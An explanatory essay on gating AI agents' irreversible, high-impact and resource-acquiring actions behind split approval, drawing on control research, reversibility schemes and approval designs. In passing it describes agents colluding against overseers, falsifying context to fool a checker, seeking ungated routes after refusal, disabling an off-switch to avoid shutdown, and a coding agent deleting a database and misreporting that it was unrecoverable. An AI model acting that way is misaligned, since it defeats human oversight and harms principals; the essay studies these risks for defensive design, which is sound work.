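# Splitting AI agents' authority only for irreversible and high-stakes actions

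## The design and the argument for it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or moving money. Suppose a software company has an agent maintain its product. The agent reads the whole codebase, edits files, runs tests and rewrites bad code, all without asking permission. But it must file a request to delete customer data, deploy a new version to production (the live system that customers use) or buy servers, and the action runs only after two independent parties, say an engineer and a separately built AI reviewer, approve it. These actions need approval because deleted data may be gone for good, a bad deployment reaches every customer at once, and more servers widen what the agent can do next, whereas a bad edit to a test file has none of these effects.

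The company is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The company gives the agent authority. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring who can do what in an agent system, defines authority as the power a system grants to perform operations or make binding decisions over protected resources. The agent also has integrated context, meaning that it alone sees the whole task, its history and its purpose.

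The company could instead have given the bug reports to one agent, the code to another and the test results to a third, so that no single agent could finish a repair. That would be full fragmentation, which divides all of a task's information and authority among several agents. The company in the example uses confined splitting. It divides authority only for a short list of gated actions, which cannot run until they have the required approvals, and leaves everything else to one agent. Any safer design carries a safety tax, which is the performance, time and money a principal gives up by not using the most capable design available. The argument for confined splitting is that it gives most of the protection of full fragmentation for a small part of the tax.

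### Why divide authority at all

If an agent cannot complete a dangerous plan alone, its principal need not fully trust it. Computer security researchers were formalising the same idea in the 1980s as separation of duty, the rule that a sensitive task must involve several distinct people. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) applies the rule to AI systems. It cites Microsoft guidance that points to financial services, where one agent prepares a transaction and another validates it.

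The rule guards against error as much as against bad intent. A language model can state falsehoods with confidence or drift away from its objective, and *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) argues that for this reason no single component should be able to turn such an error into an action. Nobody can yet tell by examining a model what it will pursue in a situation its developers never tested. An engineer can much more easily establish whether it holds the credentials to delete a database, by checking its permissions. Dividing authority makes part of the safety case depend on those permissions instead of on the model's intent.

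Adding agents does not by itself divide authority. Chen and colleagues measure division by m(x), the size of the smallest group of participants that can bring about an outcome x, such as crediting compensation to a bank client's account. If the case handler can pay directly, m(x) = 1. If the handler can only request the payment and a reviewer can only approve it, m(x) = 2. Hiring a second handler with full payment rights leaves m(x) at 1, which they call authority replication. m(x) rises only when the added participant's contribution is necessary, which they call authority separation. Full fragmentation makes m(x) at least 2 for every outcome. Confined splitting leaves it at 1 for ordinary work and, with two approvers besides the agent, raises it to 3 for gated actions.

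Existing coding agents already implement part of this design. Chen and colleagues listed 599 outcomes that matter for authority, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and worked out m(x) for each in three products. In OpenAI's Codex with approvals switched on, the assistant could reach 318 outcomes alone and needed one reviewer for another 279, about 47% of those it could reach. In Full Access mode it needed no reviewer. A split approval requires at least two distinct parties, neither of whom can grant it alone, so one reviewer is not enough. Google's Gemini CLI comes closer. In its default mode with an optional model reviewer, 473 of 552 reachable outcomes required the assistant, the user and the reviewing model together. These figures count possible outcomes, not how often agents attempt them, so we can't estimate from them how often a working agent would have to stop and wait.

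### Drexler's open agencies

Eric Drexler applied the idea of division to the whole organisation of AI work. In his technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as the mind of a single rational agent pursuing a goal. In his 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had already urged him around 1990 to publish the idea that people could get trustworthy answers from untrustworthy systems by setting up checks and balances among them.

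Drexler calls the resulting arrangement an open agency and contrasts it with a unitary agent, one system that holds the goal, makes the plan and carries it out, possibly in ways nobody can inspect. In an open agency these jobs are separate roles:

- **Proposing.** Several generative models receive the goal as a prompt and produce competing plans, most of which go in the bin.
- **Evaluating.** Other models compare the plans and look for faults in them.
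- **Choosing.** Humans pick a plan, with AI advisers that compete to point out problems.
- **Carrying out.** Specialised agents perform the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule.

Other systems watch the work and report to humans, who can revise the plan as the work proceeds. Drexler adds that these are roles rather than separate systems, so one large model could in principle fill all of them.

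That last allowance is in tension with another part of the argument. The scheme fails if the systems cooperate against the humans, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions that make such collusion easier, including few participants, free communication, and similarity, such as a shared history. Copies of one model are about as similar as participants can be. Drexler replies that sensible engineering produces the opposite conditions anyway, because a builder who wants good answers will use diverse proposers and critics, limit the channels between them, and give each only the information its task requires. This argument rests on game theory and design practice, and it leaves open how much diversity is enough.

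Another doubt is how much the human's choice shapes the plan. Choosing one plan out of n conveys log₂ n bits of information about what the chooser wants. Even someone who could compare four billion plans would convey only 32 bits, while a substantial plan contains thousands. Nearly all the content of the chosen plan therefore comes from the models that proposed it. The human can still veto plans, and feedback during revision conveys more than a single selection can. A single agent can also be given budgets, deadlines and written plans. But unlike a well-supervised single agent, an open agency has no one part that can go from a goal to action by itself.

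Drexler also limits which work is divided, but he does so by kind of task. He writes that unitary agents may be both efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks such as board games and driving, where decisions follow one another too fast for a committee. He considers open agencies suited to large undertakings such as building a factory or developing a drug. Confined splitting instead divides authority only for certain actions within a task. A single agent may plan and run a large project from end to end, and other parties come in only when it tries to take an action on the list. The people who approve a deployment under this design may never have seen the plan it is part of, let alone chosen it.

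A later argument is that agency itself can be divided, not only roles. An agent ordinarily has goals, an understanding of its situation, the capacity to plan and the capacity to act. A single person has all four, but they can come from different sources. Someone who consults a coach keeps their own goals and relies on the coach for planning. The executor of a will plans and acts for the goals of someone who is dead. An AI system might likewise plan for whatever goal it receives without having any goal of its own, though it remains unclear whether developers can build a strong general planner that has no goals. By comparison, confined splitting is a very small division. It leaves the goals, understanding and planning together in one agent and removes only part of the capacity to act.

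### What full fragmentation costs

Splitting authority only for irreversible and high-stakes actions is appealing because splitting more of the job makes the work worse. Suppose the company's repair job passes through three agents. If the one that read the complaint leaves out of its note that the customer was using an old browser, the agent that edits the code never learns this. Each hand-over takes time to write and read. Each agent also has to study some of the same code before it can do anything useful, and if two of them understand it differently, someone must notice and sort it out.

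A related loss occurs inside a single agent. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) examines the boundary between a language model and the software that runs its tools and stores its memory. That boundary makes an agent easier to log, restrict and monitor, but it also forces all relevant information through a narrow channel of text, and designers have to know in advance which facts to include. The finding applies to systems of several agents only by analogy, but the mechanism looks the same, in that information nobody writes down does not reach the other side.

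In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for thorough division, with capable systems built out of many deliberately limited agents. They concede that this means "reduced general capability per unit of compute", but judge it well worth it to be able to restrict harmful capabilities and isolate failures. They also grant that a single agent may do better where success depends on a unified context or on step-by-step reasoning. A coordinator with access to all information and tools would restore the context, but they warn that it would also bring back the all-powerful single agent one level up. Confined splitting is meant to avoid this problem by letting one agent see all the information without giving it the power to take every action.

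### The safety tax, from one average to many rates

The terms for this trade-off are recent. Wiktionary traces "alignment tax" to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent, and called the tax the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Yudkowsky had expressed the idea in terms of time in a February 2017 page titled *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on alignment tax lists as further reading. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a later variant, "safety tax", for the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one, and credits the concept to Christiano.

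*Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* divides the tax into lost performance, extra development work and delay before deployment, and measures lost performance by the additional computing a safer model needs to match the less safe one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* questions whether there is a tax at all, because GPT-4 is both far more useful and far better aligned than the raw model from which OpenAI trained it. But that example concerns training, and does little to address the delay a company faces when its agent has to wait for two reviewers to read a request.

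Why the size of the tax matters so much can be seen in Jensen and colleagues' model of competing developers. Each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety, and the safety it achieves is

s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

where X is the computing power spent on safety, p is performance, A and α describe how productive safety work is, and θ is the strength of the trade-off. When θ is large, every gain in performance makes a given level of safety dearer, and this is what a high safety tax means in the model. When θ is low, developers of similar ability keep their safety high even as they compete. When it is high, bringing rivals closer together leads them to cut corners. The results come from solving equations and not from watching firms, but they show why a design that is safe and expensive may protect nobody: in a close race, developers leave it on the shelf.

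Christiano distinguished two responses, finding ways to pay the tax and finding ways to lower it. Ozzie Gooen proposes to lower it by paying in only a few places. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, comes closest to a published argument for confined splitting. The usual objection to expensive safety measures, Gooen observes, takes for granted that they apply to every action alike. If a fraction f of actions costs k times as much as normal, the average cost per action is

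1 + f · (k − 1)

times the normal one. With k = 100 and f = 0.1%, this comes to about 1.10, the "roughly a 10% tax" of Gooen's own example. The result is sensitive to f, though. At 1% of actions the same treatment nearly doubles the bill, and Gooen's summary speaks of reserving expensive agents for under 1% of tasks, a range wide enough to hold both outcomes.

Gooen mostly has in mind heavier computation and more carefully vetted models, rather than several approvers. But one of Gooen's examples closely fits confined splitting. Companies give only a few employees access to the bank account and have everyone else file requests.

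### Four premises

Put together, the case for confined splitting runs as follows.

1. The system can recognise dangerous actions before they run.
2. Split approval stops the bad ones.
3. Dangerous actions are few enough that the cost of approving them is small.
4. An agent cannot do serious harm through ungated steps alone.

If all four hold, a principal can leave an agent its integrated context, pay a small safety tax and still be protected from the agent's worst errors and worst intentions. The conclusion needs every one of them, and a little bookkeeping shows why. Let D be the harm an unrestrained agent would do through single dangerous actions. Let q be the share of that harm which slips past because nobody recognises the action, and a the share of the rest which the approvers let through. Let U be the harm the agent can do through steps that need no approval. The harm that remains is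 then

U + D · (q + (1 − q) · a)

Premise 1 keeps q small, premise 2 keeps a small, and premise 4 keeps U small. A low value for one does not make up for a high value for another. If the gate overlooked a tenth of D and the approvers passed a tenth of what reached them, 19% of D would still get through. Perfect approvers would lower that only to 10% and would not reduce U. The sum also makes the design look better than it may be, because it treats U as fixed, when an agent that is refused approval may look for a way to its goal that doesn't need it.

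Each premise can fail in the software company without anyone breaking a rule. A routine-looking change to a retention setting might wipe the same customer records as a gated delete command, but without triggering a request for approval. Both approvers might rely on the agent's own summary of a deployment, and *The AAM/5C Model* concedes that an agent can get a false verdict from a correctly working checker by falsifying the context it passes on. If the approvers are agents that can sign off one another's requests, the separation becomes self-approval, as *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* notes. Or the company might deploy forty times a day, in which case two careful reviews per deployment would take a substantial amount of time.

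If premise 3 fails, unlike the others, the company stays safe but its overhead is no longer low. The premise is also in tension with premises 1 and 4, because the company can always catch more by lengthening the list of gated actions, but every addition raises f. With enough additions, the design comes close to full fragmentation and has much of the same overhead. The argument therefore depends on a short list of actions containing most of the danger. Gooen raises the possibility that risk is spread so widely over tasks that no one could concentrate the most intensive safeguards, and does not expect this "with decent efforts and mitigations", but offers no measurement either way. If risk were that spread out, the company would have to either gate a great many actions or leave the risk in steps that run without approval.

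## Which actions count as irreversible, high-impact or resource-acquiring

Premise 1 holds that the system can recognise dangerous actions before they run. For that, somebody has to be able to apply a definition to a single proposed action in the moment before it happens. Confined splitting uses three:

- An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost within the time that matters.
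- A high-impact action is one whose effects, if it is wrong, are large or reach many people or systems, whether or not anyone can undo them.
- A resource-acquiring action is one that increases what the agent can do later, for example by gaining money, computing power, credentials, permissions or copies of itself.

An action can have one of these properties without the others. If the software company's agent emails a customer to thank her for a bug report, nobody can recall the email, but a clumsy sentence in it does little damage. If the agent changes the layout of every page on the company's site, all customers see the change at once, but an engineer with a working rollback can restore the old pages in a minute. If the agent creates a new access key for itself, it has harmed nobody, but while the key exists the agent can reach systems it couldn't reach before. A gate that tested only for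 reversibility would stop the email and allow the site change and the new key.

Applying the first definition also requires judging what counts as "acceptable cost" and "the time that matters". Restoring a database in six hours is fast enough to undo the deletion of a newsletter's mailing list, but not of a hospital's drug charts. The command alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an action is reversible. Any test for reversibility can miss a dangerous action and let it through, or raise a false alarm and stop a harmless one.

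### Two formulas for side effects

Before tool-using agents were common, researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it, looked for a general definition of high-impact actions. A reward usually covers only the task, so the program has no incentive to avoid damaging other things. The researchers wanted a single penalty for side effects in general, so that they wouldn't have to list every object the program shouldn't break.

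Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily the agent can get from one state of the world, x, to another, y:

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N(x; y)]

Here N is the number of steps the journey takes, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and the maximum runs over everything the agent could do. R is 1 if the agent is already at y, falls as the journey gets longer, and is 0 if no route exists. The obvious measure of irreversibility would be 1 − R from the present state back to some baseline state. But this gives the full penalty to any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase has nothing more to lose by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages over all states s in the set S:

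d = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

The penalty d is the average amount by which the agent has made states harder to reach. The agent receives its task reward minus β · d. With a suitable weight β, it will walk around a vase, because the detour reduces its task reward only slightly, but it will still break eggs for an omelette, because there is no other way to make one.

Choosing the baseline is just as difficult. If it is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. In a toy simulation of a restaurant, this penalty led the agent to take a sushi dish off the conveyor belt before a diner could eat it. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase breaks in that world. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each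 action with doing nothing at that one step, and project both branches forward to include delayed effects.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, put goals in place of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with the task. Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could expect to do on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The penalty of attainable utility preservation is

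Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

where no-op means doing nothing for one step. The agent's reward falls by λ times this penalty, after a scaling that makes different situations comparable.

The vertical bars make gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues use shutdown to justify penalizing gains, even though a principal does not usually mind an agent becoming more able. Suppose the agent predicts that it will be turned off in a moment if it does nothing. By hiding in the factory, it keeps its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, so every Q_i is higher than under no-op, and a penalty on losses alone would be zero. The same is true of creating the access key. Suppose three auxiliary goals have invented values of 10, 10 and 10 if the agent does nothing, and 10, 10 and 40 if it creates the key, because the third goal needs computing power that the key unlocks. Counting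 only losses gives 0, while counting absolute changes gives 30. The method, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes, therefore measures both options destroyed and power gained in one number. This results from the absolute value rather than the switch from states to goals, and Krakovna and colleagues note that one could take absolute differences in reachability too.

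The formula can give a high-impact action a small penalty if the agent could still take that action one step later, which matters for any gate. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. With γ = 0.996, staying on for good is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling the switch is worth 249. Disabling it immediately therefore gets a penalty of only 1 when compared with waiting, but would get 250 when compared with shutdown. The version of the agent that learned without a model of its world failed the shutdown test for this reason. Looking several steps ahead restores the larger penalty, if the agent has a good enough model to do so.

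Deployed agents do not use either formula as written, for several reasons. Both teams tested in gridworlds, small boards of squares on which the agent can move in four directions or wait. Relative reachability averages over every state, and nobody can list the states of a company's computers. Attainable utility preservation needs an estimate of Q for each auxiliary goal, which Turner and colleagues' agent learned over 6,000 practice episodes on a tiny board. Five randomly generated goals were enough there, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how the method would work on a mail server. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for an agent on duty, because if its job is to watch a server, doing nothing may be the harmful choice. Finally, a large enough reward can outweigh either penalty for any irreversible act, whereas a gate takes the decision away from the agent.

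### Scores and lines drawn by hand

The practical schemes of 2026 replace the sum over all states with human judgement about kinds of action. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives each action an impact score:

I(a) = w₁ · irreversibility + w₂ · blast radius + w₃ · data sensitivity

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and blast radius means how much the action can affect. If I(a) exceeds a threshold, the action needs approval. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the weights are 0.4 for irreversibility, 0.3 for blast radius and 0.3 for sensitivity. The agent wants to send the addresses of 2,000 customers to an outside mailing firm. Nobody can recall the list once it is sent, so irreversibility is 1.0. If blast radius is 0.4 and sensitivity is 0.7, then I(a) = 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.21 = 0.73, and the agent must ask for approval. The table compares this action with the three from the start of the section,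 and all its numbers are invented.

| Action | Irreversibility | Blast radius | Data sensitivity | I(a) | Approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send 2,000 addresses to a mailing firm | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Thank one customer by email | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.43 | No |
| Change every page of the site, rollback ready | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.37 | No |
| Create an access key for the agent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.16 | No |

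The score gives a sensible result for the email. The site change passes without approval because the score is a sum, so low values can offset a high one. As long as every weight is below the threshold, no single factor can trigger an approval requirement. Raising the weight on irreversibility above the threshold would catch irreversible actions, but it would also require approval for every thank-you note. The key passes because the formula has no term for what the agent could do afterwards. Muruaga restricts authority through separate scope and budget rules, so a company that copied only the score would have nothing to trigger approval when an agent acquires resources.

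The weights come from expert rankings of actions or from an organisation's past incidents. Muruaga sets the threshold so that fewer than 1% of decisions wrongly let the agent act alone and the approval burden stays below 15%. These are calibration targets, and the evaluation in *Bounded Agents* does not show that an organisation can reach both.

Taking the minimum score avoids the offsetting problem. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person writes down what would reverse the effect of each tool that changes something. An exact inverse earns a score near 1. An inverse that works only under some condition counts if the current records satisfy that condition. Compensation, such as cancelling a booking for a fee, scores less as the loss grows. An action that uses something up permanently or has effects outside the system scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step,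 so nine reversible steps and one irreversible step score 0. The system blocks anything that scores below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues ran six models on simulated customer-service work in three domains. With the gate refusing actions, average task reward rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and domain. In the airline domain, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models, but in retail it fell from 0.383 to 0.173 for Qwen3.5-27B. Task reward does not measure prevented harm, so this drop does not show whether the gate was worthwhile. But cancelling a customer's order has lasting effects, so a system that refuses all such actions will refuse some of its ordinary work. Confined splitting would instead send the cancellation request to approvers.

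Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, restrict three kinds of authority instead of using scores. An AI system may not execute decisions with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Their examples include using force, shutting down critical infrastructure and selling high-value holdings. The system also may not directly control critical resources. Shu and Wei call this boundary physical resource mobilisation, but their list of critical resources includes privileged credentials, capital accounts and trusted communication channels as well as computing clusters and weapons. Finally, the system may increase its own permissions, capability or number of copies only at a small fixed rate unless someone outside the system approves more.

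Shu and Wei's three boundaries match the three triggers closely but not exactly. Their definition of irreversibility includes the size of the effect, so it rightly exempts the thank-you email. A large change with a working rollback would also be exempt unless it touched a critical resource. They offer a theorem that humans keep control if all three boundaries hold, but it comes close to restating its assumptions. A system with no authority over irreversible decisions and critical resources, and hardly any to extend itself, has little left to take control with. The remaining work is to decide whether a given action crosses a boundary.

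### Hard cases

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer the most detailed vocabulary for this. They sort tool calls into five classes:

- R0: the call changes nothing outside.
- R1: someone can restore the earlier state exactly.
- R2: a further action makes up for the change at a bounded, known cost.
- R3: recovery needs a human, an outside process or open-ended effort.
- R4: nobody can recall or compensate for the effect.

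An earlier state can be restored exactly only if a full record of it exists, whoever restores it can already write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The cautious rule is to class deletion with an untested backup as irreversible until somebody has done a trial restore and timed it. A backup file shows only that some copy was made, and that copy may be incomplete or take so long to restore that customers leave. The agent's own opinion is a poor substitute for this test. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* recalls that in July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a user's database and told him that restoring it was impossible. Saved checkpoints made it possible. An agent that made the opposite mistake would have treated the same deletion as reversible and bypassed the gate for irreversible actions.

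Reading confidential files can disclose them irreversibly, even though it changes no files and so looks like R0. If the agent runs on another company's model, the contents have already left the company by the time the agent has read them, and the agent may later repeat what it read. Waghmare and Sufi gate outgoing calls instead of reads. Once a session has read data, any call that could send data outside becomes R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. This suits confined splitting, because a gate on every read would remove the integrated context that the design is meant to preserve. It protects the company only if the list of calls that could send data outside is complete.

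Publishing code is similar because copies remain with anyone who downloaded it, even if the company deletes the public repository within seconds. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class deliberate delivery to outsiders as R4 even when the sender can delete the stored version. Impact varies separately from reversibility. Few people may notice a sample script, while thousands of other programs may automatically install a package update within the hour.

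A market trade can apparently be undone by making the opposite trade. Suppose the agent buys 100 shares at $50, sells them an hour later at $49.50 and pays a $5 fee each time. Undoing the mistake cost $60. That makes the purchase R2, provided the principal accepted some such loss in advance. The classification stops holding as the order grows, because a very large sale moves the price against the seller, and a short sale (a sale of borrowed shares) has no upper limit on its loss. The same kind of order, placed with the same tool, therefore stops being R2 above some amount. Waiting for approval can also cost money, since the market moves while approvers read.

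An administrator can revoke a permission at once, but this doesn't undo what the holder did with it in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi put changes of access and credentials in R3. Whether granting a permission is also resource-acquiring depends on who can use it. Giving a new employee calendar access doesn't extend the agent's reach, but giving database access to a second account that the agent controls does, and so does giving it to another agent that takes its instructions.

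People applying the same definitions to such cases will often disagree. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 real tools, and one of them then rated 148 of these, mostly by approving an AI's proposed ratings in batches. Of his ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Because of how he rated them, the match rate of about half doesn't measure accuracy. But the disagreements were about questions like those above, such as whether observation by outsiders counts and who has to carry out the recovery. Two companies with the same written policy could therefore easily end up with different lists of gated actions.

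### Classifying by tool, by parameters and by context

The simplest method gives each tool one label. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only, as destructive or as reaching outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their own classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from their draft label for 118. For 61 of those, the difference changed whether the agent would need approval. Going by the marks, 20 would run without the approval that the draft label required, and 41 would need approval that the draft label did not require. Because the labels are drafts, these disagreements don't prove the marks wrong. But the marks cannot express compensation, and the protocol's specification warns against trusting marks from an untrusted source. A single label also doesn't fit some tools, such as one that runs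 any command it receives and so can either list a folder or erase it.

An action's parameters help to classify it. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, describe a travel agent that may rebook a trip alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200, and must otherwise ask. They also separate drafting a message from sending it, though a user might ask for either with the words "notify the customer". A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but Waghmare and Sufi warn that this opening word doesn't prove the command is safe, because it can call functions with effects of their own. Their software gave the expected answer in all 738 checks, but those answers came from the same rules the software follows, so the result shows that it applies the rules as written, not that the rules are right.

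Some differences in whether an action can be undone don't show even in its parameters. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, closing and reopening a browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich editor was lost in all three. A standard command for undoing a commit, which is a recorded change in the version-control program Git, worked in ordinary cases, but when a merge was pending, it lost Git's markers for the merge. Similarly, only someone who knows what the retention setting in the earlier example governs can tell that changing it will wipe customer records.

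A workable gate combines the methods and starts strict. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any unknown call as R4, and a narrower rule can lower the class only for a form of the call that someone has described positively. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a similar order: deny rules apply first, then allow rules, and anything left over goes to a human. They warn that sorting too coarsely blocks safe actions, while sorting too finely makes the classifier a burden to maintain. A strict default misses fewer actions that need review but raises more false alarms, which create extra work. Someone also has to keep the list up to date as tools change.

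### Whether models notice by themselves

A company that finds the list too much work to write might prefer to let the agent judge when to stop and ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should act in one task of each pair. It should refuse or ask in the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a conflict between records or a risk that emerges along the way. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

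The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents stopped too late. Asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, an agent would cancel first, find no suitable seat and then report the problem, leaving the traveller without a flight. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But how well models finished tasks was largely independent of how well they held back, so general progress alone is weak evidence that this will improve.

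*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports the same order of events in a narrower setting, where a second record also matched what the user wanted to cancel. Under one test condition, in 63% of the runs in which the model Qwen3.5-27B went ahead, its final message mentioned the other match after the cancellation had gone through, too late to help the user.

These tests are harder than a gate's task, though, because the agent has to notice that a particular cancellation is a mistake. A gate only has to recognise that the action is a cancellation, and the approvers can then look for the mistake. For a known cancellation tool, a fixed rule can recognise the action without a model's judgement. So the results are strong evidence against relying on the agent to judge when to ask, but much weaker evidence against premise 1. Models also make errors in the simpler job of sorting tools.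 During Waghmare and Sufi's review, an AI recommended R0 for a tool that searches a web page because it missed an option that makes the tool write its results to a file.

The usual tests put little pressure on developers to improve. *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that none of the agent benchmarks it reviews checks whether an action left a way to undo it. They count an irreversible payment as correct if it completes the task, even if the information that justified it later proves out of date.

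### Undo, delay and escrow

Engineers can shorten this list by making some irreversible actions reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides actions into those that change nothing, those that can be exactly undone, those that can only be compensated for, and those that can be neither undone nor compensated for. Once an agent has taken an action of either of the last two kinds, a better model or prompt can't remove the resulting loss. Engineers can reduce that loss by changing the tools or workflow to add ways to compensate, make actions reversible by default, or postpone irreversible steps.

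Snapshots are the most familiar change. The software saves the old state before the agent acts, so someone can restore it afterward. IT Brew describes a product from the security company Rubrik that rolls back an agent's changes to files, databases and configurations. It also describes a cleaning company that puts new job records in a temporary buffer, where an employee can catch an overwritten entry. A plain script can also write an undo file, which records the original state or the exact operation that would restore it. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a snapshot can lower an action to R1 only if the system confirms the saved copy before the action runs. If saving fails, the stricter class applies again.

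Restoring an earlier state can destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it, and then restored the snapshot from before the agent's edit. In all eight cases, this erased the second person's work. A method that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file for a human to handle when they were on the same line. A reversible action can therefore become irreversible once colleagues have built on its result.

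How much snapshots reduce the set of actions that need approval depends on the agent's work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks and allowed private snapshots only for actions that add text to files. Only 15 of 59 such actions met the conditions. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, approval requests fell from 1,904 to 1,903. An agent that mostly edits a company's own files and databases should benefit far more, while one that mostly deals with outsiders should hardly benefit at all. Rubrik's general manager of AI told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside the company are harder to undo.

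Delay works in some of those cases. If outgoing mail waits ten minutes, the agent's decision to send it is reversible during that time. Armesto and Kolb's travel agent places a hold on a fare instead of buying the ticket, and releases the hold if nobody approves the purchase. The mail delay protects the principal only if someone checks the message before it goes out.

In escrow, a third party holds the money, code or document through the waiting period until agreed conditions are met. The agent can pay into escrow without approval, because the money can still be returned, and the release needs approval instead. One approval may cover a week of small payments. The release is still irreversible, but it happens at a point where the approvers can see everything that led up to it.

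Being able to undo an action doesn't help much with the other two triggers, high impact and resource acquisition. A bad change to every page of the site does damage in the minutes before the rollback, and an agent can use a new key before anyone revokes it. The undo mechanisms also need protection, because a snapshot protects the company only while the agent can't erase it. Deleting backups, shortening how long the system keeps them and releasing funds early therefore all have to be gated.

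## How an approval is split and enforced

After a gate recognises a dangerous action and pauses it, somebody has to decide whether it goes ahead, and the software has to enforce that decision. Premise 2, that split approval stops the bad actions, needs both. The software company's agent can ignore its two reviewers' refusal if it holds a password that works without them, and even a gate that no agent can avoid won't stop bad actions if the reviewers approve everything. The enforcement mechanism also affects the reviewers' judgement, because it determines what each of them looks at and how long an approval remains valid.

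### Four ways to split an approval

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) calls the general idea separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs one key, because different people can hold the keys, so one mistake or one dishonest person isn't enough to open it. The principle doesn't specify what the second key-holder is supposed to do. There are at least four possible roles, which protect against different things.

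Separation of duties means that whoever proposes an action cannot also approve it. David Clark and David Wilson made this rule central to their 1987 paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about leaked secrets. Businesses have long guarded against fraud and error, they wrote, by having one employee order goods and another authorise the payment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes the rule as control AC-5 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An organisation that follows AC-5 identifies which duties different people should hold and sets their access rights to match. In the software company, the agent would request a deployment and an engineer would approve it. Separation of duties alone doesn't split the approval, though, because one engineer can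 still grant it.

Under dual authorisation, the system runs selected commands only after two authorised people have approved them. The NIST catalogue lists this as control AC-3(2) and also calls it two-person control. For example, if an agent submits a request to delete customer data, an engineer and a data-protection officer both review that request, and either can block it. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where public safety may need an immediate response.

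Under a quorum rule, an action is approved once any M of N eligible approvers accept it. This helps when people are away. Suppose each approver answers within the hour 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two particular people will both answer within the hour 81% of the time, while at least two out of three will do so 97.2% of the time. The extra approver also makes a bad request more likely to pass. If everyone answers and each approver wrongly accepts 10% of bad requests, two particular people will both accept 1% of them, while at least two out of three will accept 2.8%. These figures assume that the approvers' mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic.

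With independent attestation, each party certifies a different fact. Before a deployment, a test server might certify that the tests passed and a security scanner that it found no serious flaw. Neither check assesses whether the deployment is a good idea. Attestation suits automated checkers, which can easily establish a single fact, and it can check more things than two people would by reading the same request. But each fact has only one checker, so if the test server is wrong, the scanner won't detect the error. Under dual authorisation, the second reader may catch what the first one missed.

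The measure m(x) from *AuthorityLens*, the size of the smallest group that can bring about an outcome, helps to compare the four.

| Form | Who must agree to a deployment | Smallest group, agent included |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | One engineer | 2 |
| Dual authorisation | One engineer and one AI reviewer | 3 |
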